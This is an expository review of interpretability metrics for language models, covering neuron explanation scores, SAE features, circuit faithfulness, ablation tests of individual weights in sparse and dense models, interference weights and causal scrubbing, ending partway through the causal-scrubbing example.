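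The results for neurons are harder to interpret because the team counted any single position in the model's activations as a neuron, including positions in the residual stream and in the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Most of these are channels in the sense used here, and the channels of a dense model are an arbitrary unit. The circuits also needed around 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, whereas fewer than 100 SAE features accounted for most of it. The 30 neurons that people rated were therefore a small fraction of a large and diffuse mechanism.

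The study found evidence of a gap between circuit members and randomly drawn components when the components are SAE features, but no sign of one when they are positions in a dense model. Being part of a circuit does not seem to make a component readable if it is a poor unit of analysis. Gao's observation is about models whose circuits have individually readable parts, so the natural way to check it would be to run the same test on one of those models.

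### Describing, simulating and correlating

Human raters can cover only a few hundred neurons. To cover every neuron, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

Computing their explanation score takes three steps. First, GPT-4 receives some texts along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Second, in a step called simulation, GPT-4 receives only the description and some other texts, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Third, a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real values score about 0.

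As an invented example, suppose the description is "days of the week" and the test text is "We meet on Wednesday or Thursday":

| | We | meet | on | Wednesday | or | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation between real activations *a* and predictions *p* is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²],

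where *ā* and *p̄* are the averages. Here this comes to 53.3 / √(51.3 × 85.3), or 0.81. It is a high score for a description that is badly wrong about Thursday. If the text had stopped after "Wednesday", the score would have been a perfect 1.

OpenAI scored explanations of all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. According to its summary, the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent of the total. OpenAI also found that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

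These figures look far worse than the 35 per cent that Elhage and colleagues reported, but they use a different standard, a correlation of at least 0.8 rather than a rule that covers 80 per cent of the strongest activations. The 0.8 threshold is also less strict than it looks. Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 neurons drawn at random from those that scored at least 0.8. They had another language model write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted each description, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected text on which the neuron was active, and checked whether it fitted the description.

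The neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the phrases that activated them fitted. One neuron described as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence but did respond to "Philadelphia". The descriptions were still much more predictive than random ones, which had essentially no predictive value. Within this group, descriptions with higher explanation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly to be expected, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

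The high scores come from the choice of test text. Huang and colleagues report that each score was based on five excerpts containing the neuron's strongest activations and five random excerpts. They imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the description does well on those. The mistake would show only if one of the random excerpts contained "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The description would get a perfect score about 99.5 per cent of the time, although it is wrong about half of what it covers.

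Bricken and colleagues used a version of this method with fewer of these problems. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, as the judge and drew half of its test texts from across the whole range of activations. Claude predicted activations for 540 tokens per neuron or feature. Its predictions were significantly better for SAE features than for neurons, in agreement with the human rater.

### Better descriptions of the same neurons

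Later work suggests that poor descriptions caused some of the low scores of 2023. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model from Meta. They generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the best score. They estimate the cost at 4.6 cents per neuron, or about $21,000 for the whole model.

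The number of attempts can matter a lot. In one of their examples, five descriptions of the same neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The four bad ones mentioned things like technical terms, capital letters and the quality or stability of something. The good one listed word fragments that contain or resemble "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB". Someone who had tried only once would probably have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable.

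The team also compared their descriptions with human-written ones for a subset of the neurons. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. These scores are not on the same scale as those for GPT-2 XL, where few neurons did well, so they can't be read as a great improvement. Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts for every 5 random ones, used a simulator trained for the purpose, and treated strongly negative activations separately from strongly positive ones.

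Careful descriptions written by people score only 0.55 on average, even though most of the test text is chosen to show a neuron at its clearest. Either many neurons are hard to describe in a sentence, or the simulator often fails to use a good description. An explanation score depends on the neuron, the describer and the simulator together, so a low average for random neurons cannot be attributed to the neurons alone.

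### Telling active texts from inactive ones

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with a simpler task they call detection. They developed it for SAE features, but it works for any component that is inactive on most text.

The judge, again a language model, receives a description and five short texts, and predicts for each text whether the component would be active anywhere in it. If the description is "days of the week", it should pick "The shop shuts early on Wednesday" and reject "The cat slept on the stairs". Because the judge gives one answer per text instead of a number for every token, researchers can test many more texts, including ones on which the component is only weakly active. The score measures how well the judge's answers separate the active texts from the inactive ones.

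A related test, fuzzing, checks individual tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. If a description names the right word but leaves out the context it has to appear in, it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so running both tests helps to show what is wrong with the description.

Simulation tends to score overly broad descriptions too highly. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection scoring, points out that a simulator with such a description could mark the word "stop" wherever it appears and still achieve a high correlation, even if the feature is active on only some of those occurrences. The problem was known from the start, and Bills and colleagues credit Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. Detection penalizes these mistakes if the inactive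 texts include near misses. If the inactive texts are random, few will mention Thursday, and the judge will rarely have a chance to make this kind of mistake.

Any choice of texts for writing the description also biases the result. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest activations were concise and specific but often failed on weaker ones. Descriptions written from texts across the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague to mean anything. A team could therefore get different scores for the same random sample of components just by changing which texts the describer is given.

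Even a random sample depends on the choice of text. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, and 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 per cent were never active. Researchers have to discard features with too few examples, so two teams that both sample at random may draw from different populations if they use different text.

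Automated scores are now cheap enough to use on millions of components, but they have a more basic weakness. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks. Human ratings remain expensive and imprecise. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a computer-vision paper on crowdsourced ratings of neuron explanations, uses statistical methods to choose which inputs people see and to combine their answers. Even with these methods, the expected error in the final correlation was about 20 to 25 per cent with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

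### About a hundred neurons for one behaviour

The newest evidence from dense models is much more favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues (January 2026) reused the agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked its neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, and mean-ablated all the others. They then tested the ablated model on 40 new pairs.

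Their measure of faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit retains. If *m* is the margin by which the model prefers the right verb, then

faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated).

A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb, and at about 200 the faithfulness was close to 1. Ablating those 200 also removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, so the circuit contains at most 0.04 per cent of them. (It may contain fewer than 200 different ones, because the team counts the same neuron separately at each position in the sentence.)

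Besides the change of model, two changes account for the difference from the 1,500 neurons of Marks and colleagues. Arora and colleagues counted neuron activations inside the MLP layer, whereas earlier work had counted the channels of the layer's output. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect more accurately, which put neurons on par with SAE features.

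The result undermines the usual reason for ignoring neurons, but it provides little evidence about how interpretable neurons drawn at random are. The faithfulness test doesn't use descriptions of neurons, so a circuit of 200 neurons that nobody could make sense of would score as well as 200 neurons with obvious meanings if both produced the same verbs. The team gives some evidence about meaning in a separate case study, where the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that encode steps such as the one from city to state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. But they found these neurons by starting from the behaviour, not by drawing neurons at random.

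The neurons outside the circuit also have functions. Mean ablation shows only that their variation hardly matters for choosing between "is" and "are" in a few kinds of sentence. Their variation may matter a great deal in other text, such as a recipe or a computer program.

The finding also makes the ratings from Marks and colleagues less conclusive, because most of their neurons were the wrong kind by the later paper's standards. Raters might see a clear difference between circuit members and randomly chosen neurons if both came from inside the MLP layers. Methods for finding such circuits in a dense model now exist.

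### When a neuron is active and what it does

Almost all of these ratings concern the text that activates a neuron and give little information about how its activation affects later layers. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could help later layers predict a capital letter or help count sentences, and the same description would get the same score in either case.

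Huang and colleagues tested whether the best-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL affect its output as their descriptions suggest. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they would give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to its value on a different input. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the output in this way. One possible reason is redundancy. If a model represents years with dozens of neurons, changing one will rarely affect the answer, even if its description is accurate. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they ablated attention heads and spare ones took over.

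In a one-layer model, the direct effect of a neuron or SAE feature on the output is easy to calculate, so Bricken and colleagues could check the descriptions against it. They asked Claude to predict, from a description alone, whether the neuron or feature makes a given token more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for SAE features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The neuron descriptions were thus very little help in predicting the neurons' effects on the output.

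Conversely, a feature can be hard to interpret from its inputs but easy to interpret from its outputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore proposed another score, based on interventions, which measures how much easier it is to guess a feature's description after reading text the model wrote with the feature artificially changed. If many components are like this feature, estimates based only on inputs will understate how many random components are interpretable.

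Descriptions based on a component's strongest activations can also miss its role. Choi and colleagues noticed that when a neuron contributes heavily to a particular answer, its activation is often below the extreme values they based their descriptions on. The description may then be accurate for the excerpts that activate the neuron most but irrelevant to that answer.

The most practical way to check a description is to act on it. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its answers matched the subject's gender 87.4 per cent of the time and their profession only 61.9 per cent. A human judge then read through the features in its circuit and picked out those that seemed irrelevant to profession. After the team ablated these features, the match with profession rose to 88.5 per cent and the match with gender fell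 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. The judge's reading of the features was evidently good enough to be useful. A component drawn at random from the same model has no such classifier to repair, so its description can't be tested in this way.

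## Ablation tests of individual connections

To find out what a connection contributes, researchers have to remove it and see which predictions change. They cannot rate it the way they rate a neuron, because a connection passes on its source's value multiplied by a fixed weight. All the connections that leave a channel are therefore strongest on exactly the same texts.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran ablation tests on individual nonzero weights drawn uniformly at random from the MLP layers of four small models. The goal, in Marin-Llobet's words, was to write a short piece of code that "correctly predicts when this weight matters" (quoted in Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

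One of the four models is the Python model from Gao and colleagues, in which about 99 per cent of the weights are zero. Drori trained two more for *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, both on a collection of simple English stories and with the same architecture. In one, about 98 per cent of the weights are zero, while the other is dense. The fourth is Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on a broad mix of text. Drori's pair gives the fairest comparison, because the other two models differ in their training text and architecture as well as in sparsity.

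### From an ablated connection to a Python function

For each connection, a program runs the model twice on the same text, once intact and once with the weight set to zero. At every token, it compares the two predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability that the intact model gives to a possible next token, *q* is the probability from the ablated model, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the intact model gives two tokens 80 and 20 per cent and the ablated model gives them 60 and 40, the divergence is 0.09. If the predictions are identical, it is zero.

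The program ranks the tokens by divergence and keeps the top ones until they account for 90 per cent of the total. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash then reads these tokens, with eight tokens of context on either side, and writes a Python function, called a predicate, that describes what they have in common. The predicate takes a text and a position in it and returns true or false. Gemini makes 100 attempts for each connection, and the program keeps the predicate with the best score.

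Most predicates depend on a single token. One connection in Gao's model, for example, has a predicate that is true when the token is "import" or "from", the words Python uses to load other code. Some predicates also depend on a neighbouring token, such as whether the previous word ends in "-ed", but they rarely involve more than two or three adjacent tokens.

### Scoring the function

To test a predicate, the program ablates the connection everywhere except where the predicate is true. If the predicate is right, the loss should return to normal. The program also does the reverse and restores the connection only where the predicate is false, which should make almost no difference. This gives four losses: *L*₀ for the intact model, *L*₁ with the connection ablated everywhere, *L*₂ with it restored where the predicate is true, and *L*₃ with it restored where the predicate is false. The definitions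 are

recovery = 1 − (*L*₂ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

inverse = 1 − (*L*₃ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

A connection counts as interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75 and has coverage of at most 0.5. Coverage is the share of tokens for which the predicate is true.

Suppose the loss is 2.3400 for the intact model and 2.3404 with the connection ablated, so the connection's impact is 0.0004. Restoring the connection only where the predicate is true gives a loss of 2.34004, so the recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.0004, or 0.9. Restoring it only where the predicate is false gives a loss of 2.34036, so the inverse is 1 − 0.00036/0.0004, or 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9, and the connection passes if the coverage is low enough.

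The limit on coverage excludes predicates like "always true". That predicate restores the connection at every token, so *L*₂ is 2.3400 and the recovery is 1. The reverse test restores the connection at no token, so *L*₃ is 2.3404 and the inverse is 0. The predicate therefore gets a perfect score of 1 despite having no content, and only its coverage of 100 per cent disqualifies it.

The inverse adds very little information to the recovery, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim intended it as a guard against broad predicates. Because the loss is an average over tokens, the total impact is the part from tokens where the predicate is true plus the part from tokens where it is false, provided that ablating the connection at one token doesn't change its effect at others. The recovery is the first part as a fraction of the total, and the inverse is the second, so they must add up to 1. The examples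 in the paper come close to this, with recoveries of 0.96, 0.79 and 0.34 and inverses of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.65. The coverage limit is therefore almost entirely responsible for excluding broad predicates.

A coverage limit of one half is generous. A predicate that is true for 45 per cent of tokens and captures 80 per cent of the impact would pass, but it would give a reader only a vague idea of what the connection is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim calculate that a predicate true at random tokens scores about the same as its coverage, so under this limit guesses should score no more than about 0.5.

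The tokens in a predicate also need not share anything a person would recognize. One of Gemini's predicates is true for the fragments "th", "ode" and "b". A connection would count as interpretable if a list like that captured three quarters of its impact, so a polysemantic connection can pass if its uses fit on a short list.

### How many connections pass

With 100 attempts per connection, some predicates will fit the quirks of the text they came from. To catch these, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut their text into 12 slices. They chose each predicate on one slice, then tested it on a second and on the other ten. To count toward the robust rate, their strictest measure, a connection must average at least 0.75 over those ten slices and clearly exceed a baseline for uninterpretable connections, given how much its score varies between slices.

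| Share of sampled connections that pass | Same text | One unseen slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% ± 3.9 | 35.3% ± 3.9 | 15.0% ± 1.7 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% ± 1.5 | 17.2% ± 1.4 | 9.6% ± 1.1 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% ± 1.4 | 9.0% ± 1.2 | 1.5% ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% ± 0.9 | 5.0% ± 0.6 | 0.4% ± 0.3 |

The margins are standard errors. Connections in the sparse models pass more often than connections in the dense models on every measure. In Drori's pair, the sparse model's robust rate is about six times the dense model's, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

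Other versions of the result give different figures. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop abstract on the same work, reports rates of 17–35 per cent for sparse models and 5–9 per cent for dense ones on one unseen slice. The abstract of the full paper says that 12 to 31 per cent of weights in a sparse model have a short description. That range matches none of the pooled rates in the table, and the text does not explain where it comes from. The closest figure in the text is that up to 20–30 per cent of high-impact weights in the sparse models are interpretable.

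The rate for Gao's model falls sharply under the stricter test, from 35.3 to 15.0 per cent, though some of the fall may be due to sampling. If the margins are ordinary standard errors of a percentage, the higher rate comes from about 150 connections and the lower one from about 440, so they cannot describe the same set. The stricter test also adds the averaging and the comparison with a baseline, and the paper does not report how many connections fail because of each.

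Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also used the ten slices to calculate the scores' reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores between connections that was not due to the choice of slice. In the sparse models it was around 85 to 90 per cent, so a connection that scored well on one slice usually scored well on others. In Pythia it was only 47 per cent. They conclude that dense models' apparent interpretability largely reflects the text used to measure it. However, a typical connection in a dense model has less impact, and any ratio with a very small denominator will vary widely from slice to slice. Some connections in Pythia might have a meaning that would show only with far more text.

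The rates also depend on which language model writes the predicates. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o in place of Gemini, and the rates moved by up to about 30 percentage points, twice the robust rate for Gao's model. Stronger models gave higher rates. Sparse still ranked above dense whichever model wrote the predicates, so the comparison is much more trustworthy than any single percentage. Allowing more attempts per connection also raised the rates, but the increase had mostly levelled off by 100 attempts.

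The Python code used for Gao's model is another source of error. The model's training data is not public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, an existing collection of Python code. They checked this choice by measuring the model's loss, which was 2.34 on CodeParrot, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. This is a weak check, because a Python model should do better on Python than on French anyway. Lin and colleagues had problems with ordinary Python datasets when they built their pages for the same model. The comments, names and strings contained words the model had never learned, and the texts that most activated each neuron often made no sense until the team simplified them. The 15 per cent figure could therefore be too low for code like that in the model's training data.

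All of these rates exclude weights that are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call zero weights trivially interpretable, since they do nothing, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation. In Drori's sparse model, about 20 of every 1,000 weights are nonzero, and about 2 of those pass the robust test while 18 do not. In his dense model, all 1,000 are nonzero, and 15 pass while 985 do not. The sparse model has fewer explained connections but also far fewer unexplained ones, and the number of unexplained connections matters more for understanding the whole model. A percentage that includes the zeros is much less informative, because a team could raise it just by making the model wider and setting the new weights to zero.

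### Impact and the advantage of circuits

Connections with a larger impact on the loss are easier to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted the connections by impact, meaning how much ablation changed the loss in either direction. In the sparse models, about a quarter of those with an impact of at least 0.0001 per token passed the robust test. The dense models had hardly any connections in this range, and the Pythia sample had none. Low-impact connections rarely passed. Below 0.000001, the impact is too small to separate from numerical noise, and a predicate may score well or badly by chance.

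Because pruning selects for impact, circuits can be expected to look better than random draws even if they have no other advantage. About 25 per cent of high-impact connections pass, compared with 15 per cent of connections in Gao's model as a whole. But since about three quarters of high-impact connections still fail, selecting for impact alone is very unlikely to produce a circuit in which every connection makes sense.

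The study does not compare connections inside circuits with connections outside them, so the size of that advantage is unknown. Pruning also selects for impact on one task, while the study measures impact on ordinary text. A connection whose ablation raises the loss by 1 at one token in 10,000 has the same average impact as one whose ablation raises it by 0.0001 at every token. A circuit for a rare behaviour could depend completely on the first connection and not need the second.

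A connection that matters equally on every token can't pass this test, because no predicate that is true for half the tokens or fewer can capture three quarters of an effect spread evenly over all of them. Yet "it always matters" might be a good explanation of such a connection, which may simply add a constant. Drori found something similar when he ranked whole nodes by how much ablating them hurt a task. Many of the top 20 were missing from his pruned circuits, and the missing nodes often had dense activations with no obvious meaning. He suspects that they keep the model's activations in their usual range, much as a constant would. Some of the components that do the most damage when ablated may therefore be among the hardest to interpret.

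A connection can also have little impact because its effects cancel out. If ablating it raises the loss by 0.01 at 100 tokens and lowers it by 0.01 at 100 others, its impact is zero, although it changes 200 predictions. Gemini writes predicates from the changes in prediction, but the score divides by the change in loss, so a connection like this would have no meaningful score.

Milder versions of this occur in practice. One connection in Drori's sparse model has a predicate that is true for the word "as", with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. The model does better with the connection on only at "as" than with it on everywhere, because the connection is slightly harmful elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim interpret such cases inconsistently. In their methods, they treat a recovery above 1 as a numerical problem in connections with tiny impacts, but in an appendix they treat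 a negative inverse as direct evidence of a real, localized effect. Recovery and inverse add up to about 1, so connections with a recovery above 1 will usually also have a negative inverse, and only their impact can show which interpretation is right.

### Nine connections into one neuron

The case studies show how much describing each connection can add to a neuron's label. One neuron in Gao's model has nine nonzero input weights and is active mainly on numbers. Someone who read the texts that activate it most would probably label it a digit detector.

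Gemini wrote a separate predicate for each of the nine connections. Some connections matter for numbers of a particular length (one, two or three digits), while others matter for numbers more generally or for other tokens. Unlike the label "digits", these predicates are specific enough to predict what deleting a connection will do. For example, deleting a connection for three-digit numbers should mostly affect predictions at three-digit numbers.

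Like most descriptions of neurons, these descriptions do not show how those predictions will change. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that they measure when a weight is active, not what it computes. This neuron is also not typical of the model, in which most sampled connections fail.

A larger neuron, from Drori's sparse model, shows how much can remain unexplained even in a chosen example. It is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and most negative on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 that changed a prediction most, because the other 66 had effects too small to measure. They sorted the 20 by predicate:

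- six raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speech
- three lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed"
- one lowers it on "would" and "could"
- seven respond to commas and full stops
- three respond to specific words or phrases, including "as"

Not all of these connections pass. The one for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, and its label is based partly on its resemblance to its neighbours. The grouping is still useful because it suggests that the neuron separates speech from thought, which its top texts alone would not show. However, it leaves about three quarters of this neuron's connections unexplained.

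Some connections fail only because Gemini cannot use enough context. One connection in the circuit that closes strings makes the model less likely to predict a quotation mark while a string is still open. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed predicates to check only the current token, the best recovery score for this connection was −0.98. A score that low would mean that switching the connection back on in the chosen places nearly doubled the damage done by removing it. A quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so a predicate that checks only the mark cannot distinguish the places where the connection helps from those where it hurts. When they allowed the predicate to check up to eight tokens back, the score rose to 0.83.

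Other connections may need much more than eight tokens of context. Gemini's predicates cannot check whether a phrase refers to a person, for example, and they do not track something that began 50 tokens earlier. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find. But the test also passes some connections that it shouldn't, because it accepts broad predicates and lists of unrelated tokens, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the reported rates.

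The same string circuit gives limited evidence of how circuit connections compare with others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the input weights of two neurons that detect quotation marks, one for double marks and one for single. Most scored above 0.9, far better than connections drawn at random, but one input to the neuron for double marks scored 0.00 and one input to the neuron for single marks scored 0.34. These connections into two well-known neurons are too few to estimate the difference, but the same method could score every connection in a published circuit and an equal number outside it.

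### Connections with no purpose of their own

In a dense model, some connections may have no purpose for anyone to find. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that superposition forces such connections on a model. Consider again the model that stores "inside a string", "inside a list" and "inside a comment" in two channels, as directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose that the next layer only has to pass each concept on. Multiplying the directions together gives the effective weight from each concept to each of the others:

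| | To string | To list | To comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| From string | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From list | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From comment | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The 1s are the useful entries. The −0.5s exist only because three directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. Olah and colleagues call these unwanted entries interference weights. The model may never have learned that being inside a string is evidence against being inside a list, even though someone who read the table as a program would conclude that it had. All the entries in the table are virtual weights, which the model does not store but which follow from the weights it does store.

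Olah and colleagues trained small models of this type with 100 features in 20 channels. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, with 128 features in 16 channels, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. The team asks readers to treat this work as preliminary and to have low confidence in it.

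*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a paper on methods for ranking a model's parts by importance, supports the idea that some of these weights do harm. It reports that in a toy model with a 128 by 128 table of virtual weights, keeping only the top-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero could give a lower loss than leaving the model intact.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

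One example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to finish with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Looking for a situation in which "INutions" makes sense would therefore not help a researcher explain the weight.

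Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions and whether the change improves the loss. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent improved the loss on average, 12.7 per cent had no effect, and about 40 per cent worsened it. Many estimates were too uncertain, however, to show whether a weight helped or hurt. The weights with the strongest effects on predictions were overwhelmingly helpful, while those with weaker effects were a mix of helpful and harmful. This fits the finding that high-impact connections are easier to explain, since a connection that exists by accident is unlikely to have a simple description.

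Their study also shows how examining one connection at a time can mislead. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches the feature through the attention layer, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the sum of the two inputs is nearly constant. Ablating only one of them could therefore make position look much more important to the feature than it is.

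Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested stored weights, so interference among virtual weights is only indirect evidence about the connections they studied. In the example with strings, lists and comments, a stored weight that reads the first channel passes on information about all three. If only its effect on strings is useful, ablating it will also remove its interference with lists and comments, and the affected tokens may have no simple description. This could explain the very low rates in Drori's dense model and Pythia, but so could the small impact of their connections. Neither study measured how much each factor contributes.

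Turner and colleagues' model would still be too complex to read if interference were removed. Discarding the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the weakest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, but discarding 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. They estimate that preserving 90 per cent of the total benefit from helpful weights would take 2.4 per cent of all the virtual weights, and preserving 99 per cent would take 13.6 per cent. Those shares amount to about 8 million and 45 million connections to explain, respectively, while the original model had 2.9 million parameters.

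## What a metric needs before it is worth optimising

A flawed metric does little harm if researchers use it once and report its flaws. Optimising it is riskier, because changes that only exploit a flaw can also raise the score. A metric meant for optimisation therefore has to meet stricter requirements than one used in a single study. The pass rate for connections comes closer to meeting them than the other measures described so far, but it doesn't meet them all.

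### Coverage of the whole model

The metric should cover every part of the model, or a fair sample, because a team can otherwise improve the parts the metric covers at the expense of the rest. Counting connections in the circuits for 20 Python tasks fails this requirement, because moving tangled computation from those circuits into the rest of the network would improve the score.

Even with a fair sample, someone has to decide how much weight each part gets. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections, and a team can explain 34 of them:

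| | Connections | Explained | Share of total impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Low impact | 900 | 9 | 20% |

The plain rate is 34/1,000, or 3.4 per cent. If the explained connections in each group have that group's average impact, the impact-weighted rate is 0.8 × 25/100 + 0.2 × 9/900, or about 20 per cent.

The plain rate is the chance that a connection drawn at random has an explanation, so it is directly relevant to Gao's remark about random components. But it depends mostly on connections that hardly affect anything. If the team deleted 800 of the low-impact connections, including 8 of the explained ones, the plain rate would rise to 26/200, or 13 per cent, even though the team had found no new explanations.

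The weighted rate estimates how much of the model's performance depends on connections that someone can explain. The impacts of individual connections don't simply add up, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that we understand a fifth of what the model does. If two connections do the same job and either is enough, ablating one at a time shows no impact, and both get no weight. A connection that matters only in rare situations gets almost none. A model could therefore score 99 per cent while its one mechanism for deceiving users remained unexplained, so a high weighted rate is poor evidence that a model lacks a particular mechanism.

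The weighted rate is also harder to estimate. A random sample of 100 connections would include only about 10 with high impact, so the weighted rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Drawing 50 high-impact connections and 50 others would cut this to less than 4. It seems best to sample the two groups separately and publish the rate for each, since anyone can then calculate both overall rates.

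### Tests by intervention

A description can fit the texts that activate a neuron and still be wrong about what the neuron does. The explanation score from simulation cannot detect this error, because it only compares predicted activations with real ones. A better test is to change the model in a way that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and check whether the change is in fact harmless.

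In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao favours two tests of this kind. The first, explanation substitution, extends simulation by one step. Researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions, run the remaining layers and measure the loss. If the loss stays the same, the description contains everything about the neuron that the model needs.

The neuron for days of the week shows why substitution is stricter. Its description scored 0.81 although the simulator predicted 8 instead of 2 on "Thursday". Under substitution, the later layers would receive that 8, and any harm to the model's predictions would raise the loss. A mistake that made no difference to the model would not be penalised, which is also reasonable.

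The substitution test is especially hard to pass when researchers replace many neurons at once. Choi and colleagues' descriptions had an average score of 0.61, and a correlation of 0.61 leaves 1 − 0.61², or 63 per cent, of the variance unexplained. Errors of that size in every neuron of a layer would probably ruin the layer's output. Gao and colleagues point out that when a feature's strength of activation carries information, the explanation has to predict that strength as well.

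### Causal scrubbing

Gao's second test checks an explanation of a whole mechanism. It comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that wanted to replace the ad hoc checks researchers were using. Researchers write their explanation as a diagram of simple steps and match each step to a part of the model. The diagram determines which values inside the model they should be able to swap without changing its behaviour.

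Take a model that receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. It permits two kinds of replacement:

- A part in the diagram can take its value from any other input that gives the same answer at that step. On (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3, so A's values on these inputs should be interchangeable.
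- Anything the diagram leaves out can take its value from any input at all. This applies to C, and also to the second and third numbers on their way into A.

A program works back from the output to the input and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run. It repeats this with many random choices and compares the average performance with the intact model's.

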